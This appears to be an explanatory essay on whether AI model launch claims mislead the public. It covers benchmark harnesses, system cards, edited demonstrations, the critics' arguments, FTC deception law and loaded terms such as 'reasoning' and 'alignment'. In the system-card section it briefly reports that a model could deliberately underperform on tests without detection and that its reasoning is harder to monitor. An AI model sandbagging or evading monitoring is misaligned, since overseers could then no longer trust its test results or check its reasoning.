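# Claims made at AI model releases, and the charge that they deceive

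## What a model release contains and who checks it

A company usually announces a new AI model with a post on its website, a table of test results, some demonstrations, a technical report on safety, and terms of use for the model. The developer's statements about the model in these materials are release claims. Customers choose products based on them, journalists repeat them, and investors and legislators act on them, often before anyone outside the company has spent much time with the model.

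A group of AI ethics researchers argues that release claims routinely mislead the public about what models can do and how open and safe they are. To judge this deception critique, a reader needs to know what release documents contain, who writes them and who can check them.

### The parts of a release

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 had all the usual parts. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" ("aligned" means, roughly, that a model does what its makers and users intend). Company staff write such posts for customers and the press, and some of the claims are much easier to check than others. Nobody can check "most intelligent" without first defining it, whereas a score of 98% on a named mathematics test is much easier to check. The launch also included praise from firms that had the model early, such as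 the trading company Jane Street, which reports excellent results on its own coding tests that outsiders have to take on trust.

The table of benchmark scores follows the prose. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Astra's table has forty rows, with columns for Astra, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and models from Anthropic and Google. An outsider with access to the model and enough money could repeat many of the tests. Eight rows have "internal" in their names, and only OpenAI has the tasks for those. The alignment rows are the hardest to compare, because five of the six show no score for any rival.

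These tables are advertising, but companies do publish comparisons that they lose. OpenAI lists Astra at 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, against 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's product page for a later model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead on a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%.

A first-party evaluation is a test that a developer runs or reports on its own model, and a third-party evaluation is a test that somebody else runs. One table can include both. OpenAI ran the HealthBench Professional medical test on Anthropic's models, so the third-party tester for those scores was a competitor.

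### One score and what it leaves out

Astra's most quoted result was 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that people can solve without instructions. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that built the benchmark, ran the model in two ways and reported scores of 99.9% and 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Both tests used the same model but different harnesses. A harness is the prompts, tools, retries and budget that a tester gives a model. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that earlier work stays available. With those features on, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort (the setting for how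 much it reasons before answering) at "none".

OpenAI disclosed its choice of harness in a footnote, saying that the harness changes two settings "to better match real-world performance". That is a fair reason, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that any developer who pays for access can use the same features. But the neighbouring cell in the table gives GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, a figure that, according to The Next Web, came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, an eightfold improvement, while a reader of the table alone would infer one closer to thirteenfold.

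The 99.9% score alone also doesn't show that the run cost $18,817 or that it was the best of six runs at different effort settings. OpenAI notes under its tables that it reports the maximum at any effort. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so small differences between models may be noise. The score also can't establish general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and most of the world doesn't. ARC Prize explicitly declined to draw that conclusion.

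### Demonstrations, system cards and terms of access

A launch post usually shows the model at work in short videos, which staff choose and edit. OpenAI gives the true running time for its computer-use clips and says in a footnote that they are "edited excerpts". Once the model is available, outsiders can try the same task, but they can't find out how many attempts came before the one shown.

Outsiders can check some demonstrations without trusting the developer. With Astra, OpenAI published two results about prime numbers, including a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart. The best bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240. The complete proof is public, and any competent mathematician can check it without knowing anything about the model.

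A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Its readers are mainly researchers, regulators, specialist journalists and the security staff of large customers. It tends to contain the less flattering material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection when instructed to. Companies sometimes publish these cards late or not at all. They also revise them. OpenAI's change log for Astra has six entries from the first month, one of which replaces the model's scores on a health test because the company had misconfigured the original run.

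Most results in a system card come from the developer's own evaluations, and whether outsiders can check them depends on how much of the method the developer describes. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers interviewed for *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), found "barely any details about the evaluation" behind one headline safety figure in Astra's card, the rate at which the model makes things up. OpenAI did not even give the number of test questions. Without such details, no one can repeat the test or work out how much of a change in the score is due to chance.

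The last part of a release is the terms of access, which a company's lawyers and product managers write for users. These terms determine what people outside the company can examine. A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Astra is a closed-weight model, which means OpenAI keeps the weights and sells use of the model. At launch, it charged $10 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $50 per million of output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, under a licence that may carry conditions, and test the model without asking the developer, though the training data may still be secret.

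The version of a closed model on sale may differ from the version in the score table. OpenAI reports 100% for Astra on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it ran the test with its production safeguards switched off. The public version refuses to write such attacks, so an ordinary customer who tried to reproduce the score would fail whether or not the claim was true. Anthropic handles the problem by giving the two versions different names. Its *System Card* (2026) for the September release describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model in two configurations, with additional safeguards on Fable, the one for general use. On the later Anthropic page, the cybersecurity scores in the Fable 5.2 column are labelled "Mythos 5.2". The labelling is honest, but a hurried reader could still credit Fable with those scores.

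### The critics

The critics' best-known work is a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's ethical AI team. Gebru told the podcast Reimagining the Internet that the paper began when colleagues at Google asked her team what to worry about in large language models, the kind of AI that learns from enormous amounts of text. She asked Bender for a paper she could cite, and Bender sent her an outline of one the next day.

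The title compares such a model to a parrot, which can repeat human speech without understanding it. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, the draft described four risks: large models consume a lot of energy and money, their training data is too vast for anyone to audit, they divert research effort from better approaches, and their fluent text easily fools people. The last risk is the most relevant to release claims.

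Gebru left Google in December 2020 over this paper, and the two sides dispute whether she resigned or was fired. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google AI, told staff that Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions. Gebru says Google fired her. By her account, she had asked to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, and learned that her job was over when she could not log in to her work account. Dean also told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and ignored relevant recent research. MIT Technology Review counted 128 references in the paper, and Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, said publicly that the company had checked his own submissions only for sensitive material, never for their coverage of the literature. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

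Gebru went on to found the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the sociologist Alex Hanna, another former Google employee, later joined. Critics also work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, where the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf became chief AI scientist. Several of these critics have worked at the companies they criticise, so they know how the companies produce these documents, and some also have a grievance.

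Mitchell and Gebru helped invent these documents. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they published with seven colleagues in 2019, proposed that every trained model come with a short, frank account of what it is for, how its makers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. The proposal followed work by Gebru and Joy Buolamwini showing that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The system card is a longer document that developed from the model card. Gebru and her colleagues intended model cards to encourage candour, and the secrecy of AI companies is now one of her main complaints. On Reimagining the Internet, she objected that OpenAI would not disclose the design of its models or the data behind them. OpenAI's card for Astra includes only one sentence about the data in its section on data and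 training.

### The evaluators

Outside testers are a separate group from the critics, with different funding and access. Most of them work from public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Developers that give testers more access usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues want proper audits instead, at four levels of assurance. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible. Some of these researchers work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they may have an interest in the proposal.

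The best-resourced evaluator is the UK government's AI Security Institute, which is part of the Cabinet Office and puts its budget at £66 million a year. Its collaborations with developers let it test leading models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit it and its American counterpart with finding safety problems that companies then fixed before launch.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI systems, is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it does accept model access and large amounts of free usage from them. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected how it designed the exercise and which of their redactions it contested.

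Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI progress, takes money directly from AI companies. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, including model evaluations for the last two, though the largest entry is a $22.7 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The OpenAI work includes developing FrontierMath, the source of Astra's 98% in mathematics. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had apparently told Epoch AI not to disclose the funding until the day OpenAI unveiled its o3 model, in a demonstration that included a FrontierMath score.

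ARC Prize also runs on donations, and it announced that five AI laboratories were sponsoring ARC-AGI-3. Under its testing policy, sponsors get no access to the hidden tasks and no say over methods or timing, and the companies whose models it tests must agree not to retain the questions. The hidden tasks guard against contamination, the overlap between a model's training data and the test that scores it. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every Astra run in ARC Prize's published table cost more than $17,000. Nothing suggests that this favoured OpenAI, since the run with the lower score also exceeded the cap. The Astra launch post includes admiring quotations from staff of both ARC Prize and Epoch AI, so its readers first see these evaluators as endorsers.

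University researchers such as Reuel and Hardy live on salaries and research grants, and they usually have the least access. In the Astra case they worked from the published system card and identified what OpenAI had left out of it.

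## The argument that model releases deceive

The fullest statement of the deception critique is Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025), a book for general readers. They call artificial intelligence "a con" that enriches a few large companies at everyone else's expense, and they call the sales talk behind it "AI hype". They define hype as promotion that exaggerates a product and pressures people to buy or invest early or else miss out. For example, managers hear that competitors will overtake them, and students hear that their classmates will get the jobs.

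The book objects to the name "artificial intelligence" and to the lack of evidence for what companies say their products can do, two complaints that are easy to confuse.

### The name "AI"

Bender and Hanna regard "AI" as a marketing term that covers several unrelated kinds of automation. Some programs make decisions, such as whether to grant someone bail. Others classify images, recommend films, turn speech into text, or generate text and pictures. They object to the shared label because it makes one program seem more credible on the strength of another. Someone who has enjoyed talking to a fluent chatbot may be more willing to trust an unrelated program that decides who gets social benefits.

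According to Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the term "artificial intelligence" began as a sales pitch. For a 1956 summer project, the computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name that would tie together diverse problems, appeal to a funder and distance the project from cybernetics, a neighbouring field.

Gebru makes the same argument as an insider. In *Don't Fall for the AI Hype*, an interview on the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, she said she earned her doctorate in Stanford's AI Lab but never called herself an AI researcher until the term became fashionable. She blames researchers as well as companies. A name like "neural network" expresses an aspiration, but the public takes it for a description. She also thinks that talk of machines with their own agency suits the companies, because people then ask what the machine will do instead of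 what its makers did.

This history can't show that any particular release claim is false. A model's score of 98% on a mathematics test doesn't depend on what its makers call it. Part of the argument is also out of date. Bender writes that the systems under the label are all separate and purpose-built, and that lumping them together creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. That is still a fair point about a face-matching program and a chess program, but it is much weaker for the models that companies now launch, because OpenAI tested a single model, Astra, on mathematics, medicine, unfamiliar games and computer use.

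### Whether the product works

The complaint about evidence is more serious. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, a 2022 paper by Deborah Raji and three colleagues, argues that people debate the ethics of AI systems before anyone has shown that the systems work. Suppose a company sells software that it says can recognise criminals from photographs of their faces. People who debate whether the software is equally accurate for every race are already assuming that it is accurate for somebody. Raji and her colleagues call such tasks conceptually impossible, because nothing in the data has any causal connection to what the software is supposed to predict.

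In Bender's summary, the paper sorts failures into four groups:

- **Conception:** the task is impossible, in principle or in practice.
- **Engineering:** the developers designed or built the system badly, or left out safety features.
- **Deployment:** the system breaks down under ordinary use, under attack, or when users do something unexpected.
- **Communication:** the sellers falsify, overstate or misrepresent what the system does.

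Misleading release claims belong to the last group, which Bender thinks makes all the others more dangerous. The taxonomy has influenced work beyond that of the critics. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces it and adds that misleading advertising could become a substantial source of risk.

Raji and her colleagues worked from a database of documented failures, which can show how systems fail but not how often, because nobody has counted the systems that worked. Their demand for proof also applies to critics, who need a test to support the claim that a product doesn't work as much as a company needs one to support the claim that it does.

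The physicist Savannah Thais offers a standard that both sides could use. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) defines AI hype as any claim about a system's performance or abilities that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support means reproducible research, described precisely, with results that hold outside the original experiment. Under this standard, a developer whose model did well on a multiple-choice test should report that result rather than claim that the model understands language. A claim can be hype and still turn out to be true, because the company may have guessed right. Most claims made on launch day, including those by critics, would fail this strict standard.

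### The argument in steps

The critics don't set out their reasoning as premises and a conclusion, but it comes to something like this:

1. A release is a commercial communication.
2. The company controls most of the evidence for what it says.
3. Its errors therefore lean towards overstatement.
4. Readers should therefore discount its claims until someone else has checked them.

The claim that releases are commercial is easy to support. Private investment in AI reached about $151 billion in 2024, by the figures Bender cites, and a launch is when a company has investors' attention. Thais describes a "novelty trap", in which plentiful money and short deadlines reward developers who exaggerate the speed and originality of their work and play down its problems. Refuting this step of the argument would require showing that commercial staff have little influence on release documents, or that buyers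 and investors ignore them. The step fits the launch post better than the system card, which can include admissions unlikely to attract subscribers, such as OpenAI's that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) compares exaggerated claims about AI to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their environmental virtues. Both practices exploit the fact that outsiders find technical claims hard to verify. But OpenAI's control of the evidence varies from claim to claim. It has full control over the results of its internal tests and none over a published mathematical proof. When an outsider repeats one of those tests, OpenAI no longer controls the evidence from it.

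The argument depends most on the claim that errors are mostly overstatements. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to expect this, but someone still has to measure it. It can also happen without dishonesty. Suppose a model's true score on a benchmark is 70%, and repeated runs scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of two points. A company that runs the test six times and publishes the best result will, on average, publish about 72.5%. If it published a randomly chosen run instead, its errors would cancel out over many releases, but when it publishes the best run, almost all of its errors are overstatements.

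Thais also cites a case of dishonesty, in which the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in pictures, to get better figures for its marketing.

Outsiders did catch Baidu, and the companies' defenders can say that users expose false claims within days. Thais herself notes that some claims were quickly debunked, such as the scientific reasoning credited to a short-lived model called Galactica. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, reasons similarly in its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983). It says it will look closely before bringing a case over a product that is inexpensive, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because a seller who wants repeat customers has little reason to lie about it.

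This reply works for some claims. A programmer can tell within a week whether a new model writes decent code, but users can't find out that quickly how often it makes a rare and dangerous mistake, or what data it learned from. If users are the main check on companies, we should expect overstatement to be most common where users can't detect it.

Users also can't check promises about later models. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender calls these promises "citations to the future". She says that nobody defends a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon by saying a later one will get 50, and that AI is the only technology people judge by what later versions will do. She exaggerates a little, since investors also fund fusion reactors and untested drugs based on promises, but customers don't usually buy products for what later versions will do.

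Companies may also understate their use of AI, and they have a motive to do so where customers dislike it. *AI-washing* (2025), a study of how consumers react to deceptive claims about AI, treats both understatement and overstatement as deception. Its example of understatement is health insurers such as UnitedHealth, which denied using AI to decide claims while acquiring companies known for predictive software. The study calls it only plausible that these denials differed from reality.

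The last step is advice, so no experiment can refute it, but experiments can show how much to discount a company's claims. If outsiders who repeat coding tests usually get scores two points lower than the company did, a reader should take two points off the company's scores. Bender wants developers to test systems "severely" before anyone uses them, which means with tests that a system would probably fail if the claims about it were false. But a reader who ignored every claim until such tests were done would lose information. Anyone who dismissed the Astra launch as hype would have missed a real improvement on ARC-AGI-3.

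### What "deceive" means

The word "deceive" covers several faults, and people who agree on the facts of a release can still disagree about whether it deceived anyone. An invented example of a launch claim is "In testing, our brilliant new model Heron fixed 90% of software bugs without human help."

If Heron fixed only 60% of the bugs and the writer knew it, the sentence is a lie. On the traditional philosophical definition, a liar says something they believe to be false and intends the listener to believe it. If a faulty script had miscounted the results and everyone at the company believed the 90% figure, the sentence would still be false, but nobody would have lied.

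Now suppose the figure is right, but the test consisted of 200 short bugs that engineers had already located. The company's claim is true, but it will lead many readers to the false conclusion that Heron can fix nine out of ten bugs in their own software. Philosophers generally count this as deception if the company meant readers to draw that conclusion. Vague or humanlike wording makes such conclusions easier to draw, and *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that hype depends on them.

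The company may also have omitted something, for instance that a third of Heron's repairs broke another part of the program. The word "brilliant" is puffery, a boast too vague for anyone to rely on.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* describes a further fault, which is making a claim without caring whether it is true. This differs from lying because a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. If the writer copied "90%" from a colleague's slide without asking what it measured, and would have used any other impressive number just as happily, the sentence is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense even if the figure is correct.

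Most of these distinctions depend on what the writer believed or intended, which outsiders can rarely find out. The FTC's test mostly avoids this problem. The agency finds deception where a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. It doesn't have to show that the seller meant to mislead or that anyone was actually misled.

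Under this test, the lie about Heron and the honest miscount are equally deceptive. Both give buyers a false figure for the product's performance, and the FTC presumes that such express claims matter to buyers.

Whether the claim about the 200 easy bugs is deceptive depends on who reads it. The FTC judges an advertisement for specialists by what they know, and experienced engineers may realise that the bugs in a test are tidier than those in real software, but the owner of a small online shop probably wouldn't. When a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A footnote describing the test might not protect the seller, because reasonable people may read only the headline. The same question applies to OpenAI's footnote about its harness for ARC-AGI-3, though a business that spends heavily on AI may well read footnotes.

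The FTC treats an omission as deceptive only if the missing fact was needed to keep the claim from misleading people. The fact that a third of repairs break something else would surely qualify. The FTC would normally ignore "brilliant" as puffery, but it once rejected that defence from a company that had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the surrounding claims were so exaggerated that the phrase would add to buyers' belief in them.

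The two approaches differ most over the number copied from a slide. If the number is correct and gives a fair picture, it doesn't harm consumers and isn't deceptive under the FTC's test, regardless of how Frankfurt would judge the writer. But a company that never asked what its number measured will struggle to support it if the agency demands evidence.

The FTC made that demand of Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised an accuracy of 98%, but the FTC found 53%, according to the law firm Benesch, and guessing would get about half right. The lawyer Anthony DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that Workado said it had developed the tool on a broad range of writing, including blog posts, but the underlying model had learned mainly to classify academic work. Much as in the invented case of Heron, the company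 made a broad claim about a narrow product.

DiResta also describes a cruder case, in which several companies sold an advertising service called "Active Listening" that supposedly chose its targets by listening to people's conversations through their smart devices. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of email lists from data brokers, resold at a markup.

The US advertising industry's own review body, the National Advertising Division, finds similar faults, though its decisions aren't legally binding. Holland & Knight (2026) list advertisements for AI features that don't exist yet, demonstrations that the product can't consistently match, and claims of higher productivity that rest on users' impressions.

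The Trump administration has told the FTC not to burden AI innovation unduly, but the agency still pursues false claims about products. Under a policy statement it proposed in July 2026, an AI system's wrong answers would not be deceptive in themselves. DiResta writes that a company could still break the law by misrepresenting how likely wrong answers are, and that a disclosure hidden in the terms of service would not protect it. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the agency also acts when the misled customers are businesses. None of the cases DiResta describes involves the launch of a leading model, so they show how the test works but not how it would apply to OpenAI or Anthropic.

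### Sincere developers and real harm

Developers may sincerely believe what they publish, in which case they are not lying. But sincerity is almost no defence under the FTC's test for deception, where it matters mainly for statements of opinion.

The word "con" in the title of Bender and Hanna's book suggests intent, which is the harder charge to prove. But in the text they allow that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing, and say that what matters is that the marketing lets them sell the product. Gebru's complaint does not depend on bad intent either. In Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru*, she calls AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy" and says that researchers neglect basic practices, such as keeping test questions out of the training data. She concludes that the field is misleading. Thais also says that hype can arise by accident. Most of these critics' evidence shows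 that companies mislead people, and much less of it shows that they intend to.

Some of the harm critics describe falls outside the FTC's test, which concerns people choosing whether to buy a product. *Frugal AI* (Gebru, 2026) describes small companies that build language tools for Ethiopian and Ghanaian languages. When Meta announced No Language Left Behind, a model that it said could translate 200 languages, including 55 African ones, potential investors told some of these companies to close because Facebook had solved the problem. Gebru heard this from the companies, and she doesn't say how many lost funding. If her account is right, the announcement did damage whether or not it was accurate, because investors assumed that if the model covered a language, it did so well enough that nobody else needed to try. Those investors weren't choosing whether to buy Meta's product, so the FTC's test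 doesn't cover this harm.

### Every release, or most of them

Bender and Hanna's more sweeping statements suggest that every release misleads. A single straightforward release would refute that claim. Even a release that misleads in one place can be accurate in another, as with the proof about prime numbers in the Astra launch. Someone could defend the claim by arguing that anything sold as "AI" misleads through its name alone, but it would then be true by definition and wouldn't help a buyer decide which claims to doubt. Bender and Hanna don't go that far, and they accept that some machine-learning tools are well tested and useful, such as modern spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the most attention.

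The statistical version of the argument is only that release claims overstate more often than they understate. It is more plausible and takes more work to establish. Researchers would have to list a set of release claims before anyone had checked them, get outsiders to repeat the tests, and record how far each published figure was from the outsiders' figure. If claims were not biased towards overstatement, the errors would fall above and below the true value about equally often. Among 100 independent errors, the probability of finding 65 or more overstatements by chance is less than 1 in 500, so such a result would be strong evidence for the critics. An even split would count heavily against them. The researchers should also count different kinds of claim separately, because outsiders check coding scores far more than statements about safety.

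The critics' examples can't replace such a sample. Bender and Hanna say that on their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, they "find the worst of it" and take it apart. The FTC picks cases it expects to win. These examples prove that misleading claims occur and show how they work, but not what a typical release is like.

A critic can also interpret the evidence so that nothing counts against the critique. Bender treats companies' warnings about their own models as marketing too. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender's remark to the BBC that they are part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". If boasts and warnings are both marketing, and admissions of weakness are a way of appearing honest, then no release could be evidence of candour.

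Bender has a partial answer, because companies claim their technology is powerful both when they boast about it and when they warn about it. If she is right, companies will not regularly describe their models as weaker than outsiders find them. Anyone can check this if the critics say beforehand which results would change their minds. The critics also have to accept the same checks on their own claims about what models can't do, some of which have been wrong.

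## Wording and demonstrations that suggest more than was tested

A company can exaggerate through the words and pictures in a launch even if all the numbers it publishes are correct. The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that the model had better reasoning and felt more human, and that it had trained the model to be more honest. "Reasoning" and "honest" have both ordinary meanings and narrower ones that engineers can test, and readers can't tell from these claims which meaning OpenAI tested.

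### Words with two meanings

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, by Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni, argues that AI companies and researchers benefit from polysemous words, which have several related meanings. The public hears the everyday meaning, and when a critic objects, the speaker can say they meant the technical one. LaCroix and his colleagues call this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight".

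One example is the word "reasoning". In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google reported that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. They left open whether the network was really reasoning, but they titled the paper "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Suppose a company announces that its model reasons about contracts, and a lawyer who bought it finds that the steps it writes don't support its conclusions. The company can reply that "reasoning" meant the intermediate text. That is correct as a technical definition, but the lawyer bought the product because she took the word in its ordinary sense.

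"Hallucination" normally means perceiving something that isn't there. A chatbot that cites a non-existent article has produced a likely sequence of words by the same process that produces its correct citations, without misperceiving anything. The medical word makes this sound like a passing illness. LaCroix and his colleagues trace the term to a 1982 Cambridge report on automatic summaries, so it didn't start as a marketing ploy. The report used it for complete misreadings that came without warning, and concluded that it would probably be better for the program to produce nothing.

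LaCroix and his colleagues hold speakers responsible for misreadings they could foresee and avoid, even if they didn't plan to deceive. The charge holds only if readers do take the broad meaning. The paper calls this "virtually guaranteed" when the audience is not expert, but it doesn't measure how often it happens.

McDermott made this complaint in 1976. His paper *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* ridiculed fellow AI researchers for "wishful mnemonics", his term for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. A programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott advised calling it G0034 instead, then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 did some part of understanding. He thought that programmers mostly misled themselves, and he admitted to the mistakes he was mocking, according to a summary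 by Ireson-Paine. Such names then circulated mainly among specialists who knew their limits, but now they appear in advertisements.

### Two launch phrases

McDermott's advice also works on launch posts. A reader can cross out the suggestive word and look at what evidence is left.

Before the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student. He said GPT-5 was the first model that felt to him like an expert in any topic, "like a PhD-level expert". On the launch livestream, he compared it to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything", PBS's *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update* reports. Nobody can contradict the remark to journalists, because it describes Altman's own impression. The livestream remark still begins with "It's like talking to", but it sounds much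 more like a statement of the model's qualifications.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 measured something narrower than doctorate-level expertise. Fortune's *GPT-5 is finally here* (2025) lists record results in mathematics, coding and health, and says that GPT-5 beat OpenAI's other models on tasks from more than 40 occupations, including law and engineering. Beating those models doesn't show that GPT-5 matches an expert. OpenAI also reported a high score on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test written by people who had doctorates or were close to getting them. This score is probably the best support for the comparison to a doctorate, but answering such questions is a small part of what a doctorate involves.

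The livestream claim would be true only if GPT-5 matched specialists in every field at their actual work, including long projects and recognising when they don't know something. Testing this would require giving the model and specialists the same work and comparing the results. There was already evidence against the claim that it was an expert in "anything". *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that GPT-5 scored 9.9% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, while xAI's Grok 4 scored 16%. OpenAI was also more careful about medicine, where it stressed that ChatGPT doesn't replace professionals, according to the technology news site DIGIT. In IBM's *GPT-5 wants to be your coder, tutor and thought partner*, PJ Hagerty, whose job at IBM is to promote AI, praised the model for business use but said it does not talk like a legitimate PhD-level expert.

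The phrase has since become easier to defend, at least in mathematics. The result on prime numbers that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra improved on specialists' work, which most doctoral theses don't do, but it isn't evidence that Astra has expertise in labour law.

OpenAI described Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". LaCroix and his colleagues point out that in public debate, "alignment" suggests moral harmony between a machine and human values. In practice, developers measure narrow stand-ins for it. OpenAI's launch table gives Astra's results on six such measures, and readers can compare it with another company's model on only one of them. Even if every figure is correct, the table doesn't support a world ranking.

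### Google's Gemini video

Demonstrations, like wording, can suggest more than a company tested. When Google launched its Gemini model on December 6, 2023, it released a six-minute video called *Hands-on with Gemini*. In the video, a pair of hands drew a duck while a synthetic voice commented on the picture. The voice also followed a ball hidden under shuffled cups and recognised rock, paper, scissors from hand gestures. The video looked like a spoken conversation with a model that was watching live video.

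The conversation in the video did not take place. Google told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that it had made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". A post on Google's developer blog showed some of the prompts, which gave the model more help than viewers saw. In the video, the model seems to work out by itself that the hands are playing rock, paper, scissors. In the post, staff gave it pictures of all three gestures together, asked what they were doing, and hinted that it was a game. In another scene, a person shows the model drawings of the Sun, Saturn and the Earth and asks if they are in the right order. The typed prompt also told the model to consider distance from the Sun.

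Google said in the video's YouTube description that it had reduced the delays and shortened the model's answers. A viewer who read this would conclude that the editors had cut some waiting time. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, later said that the prompts and answers were real and that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini could look like. This is a reasonable defence of a concept film, but Google had called the video a hands-on session in its title. Gemini could identify the pictures, though Google hadn't shown that it could follow live video, pick out what mattered without a hint, or answer at the speed of speech, which are the abilities that would make such an assistant useful.

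Five months later, Google showed a film of a prototype assistant that did respond to live video. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the audience that each part was shot in a single take, in real time. Viewers therefore knew how the film had been made, although they still couldn't know how many takes had failed.

### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the order adopts the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people.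 This far broader definition includes spam filters and software that suggests films.

The order argues that today's leading systems far exceed what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that Trump calls the new name "a much more accurate term". The name may suit a model that beats specialists on difficult problems, but the definition also covers every other system, so even a spam filter gets a name that suggests the abilities of the best models. Bender and Hanna make the same complaint about the label "AI", and it applies more strongly here. The language writer Tony Thorne asked ChatGPT about the two terms. Its answer, which Thorne (2026) reproduces in *Intelligence(s) rebranded*, favoured the old term and included the point that the new one can make a prediction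 "sound like a description of an existing reality".

So far, the order has mostly produced inconsistency. Giella found a State Department page that describes a programme as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times, and California has told its agencies to keep the old term. Wiley expects the new term to spread to agencies' requests for bids. A company could then sell the government a modest product and truthfully advertise it as Super Intelligence under the order's definition. A narrower definition would prevent this. The president's science adviser had until November 28 to propose one for legislation, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

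### Experiments on readers

Critics of this vocabulary assume that it changes what people believe, and several experiments have tested this. For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, either in humanlike language or with that language removed. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in humanlike language, though the type of product and the kind of wording made some difference. The result is evidence against a common version of the critics' argument, and Bender, a leading critic, co-wrote the paper.

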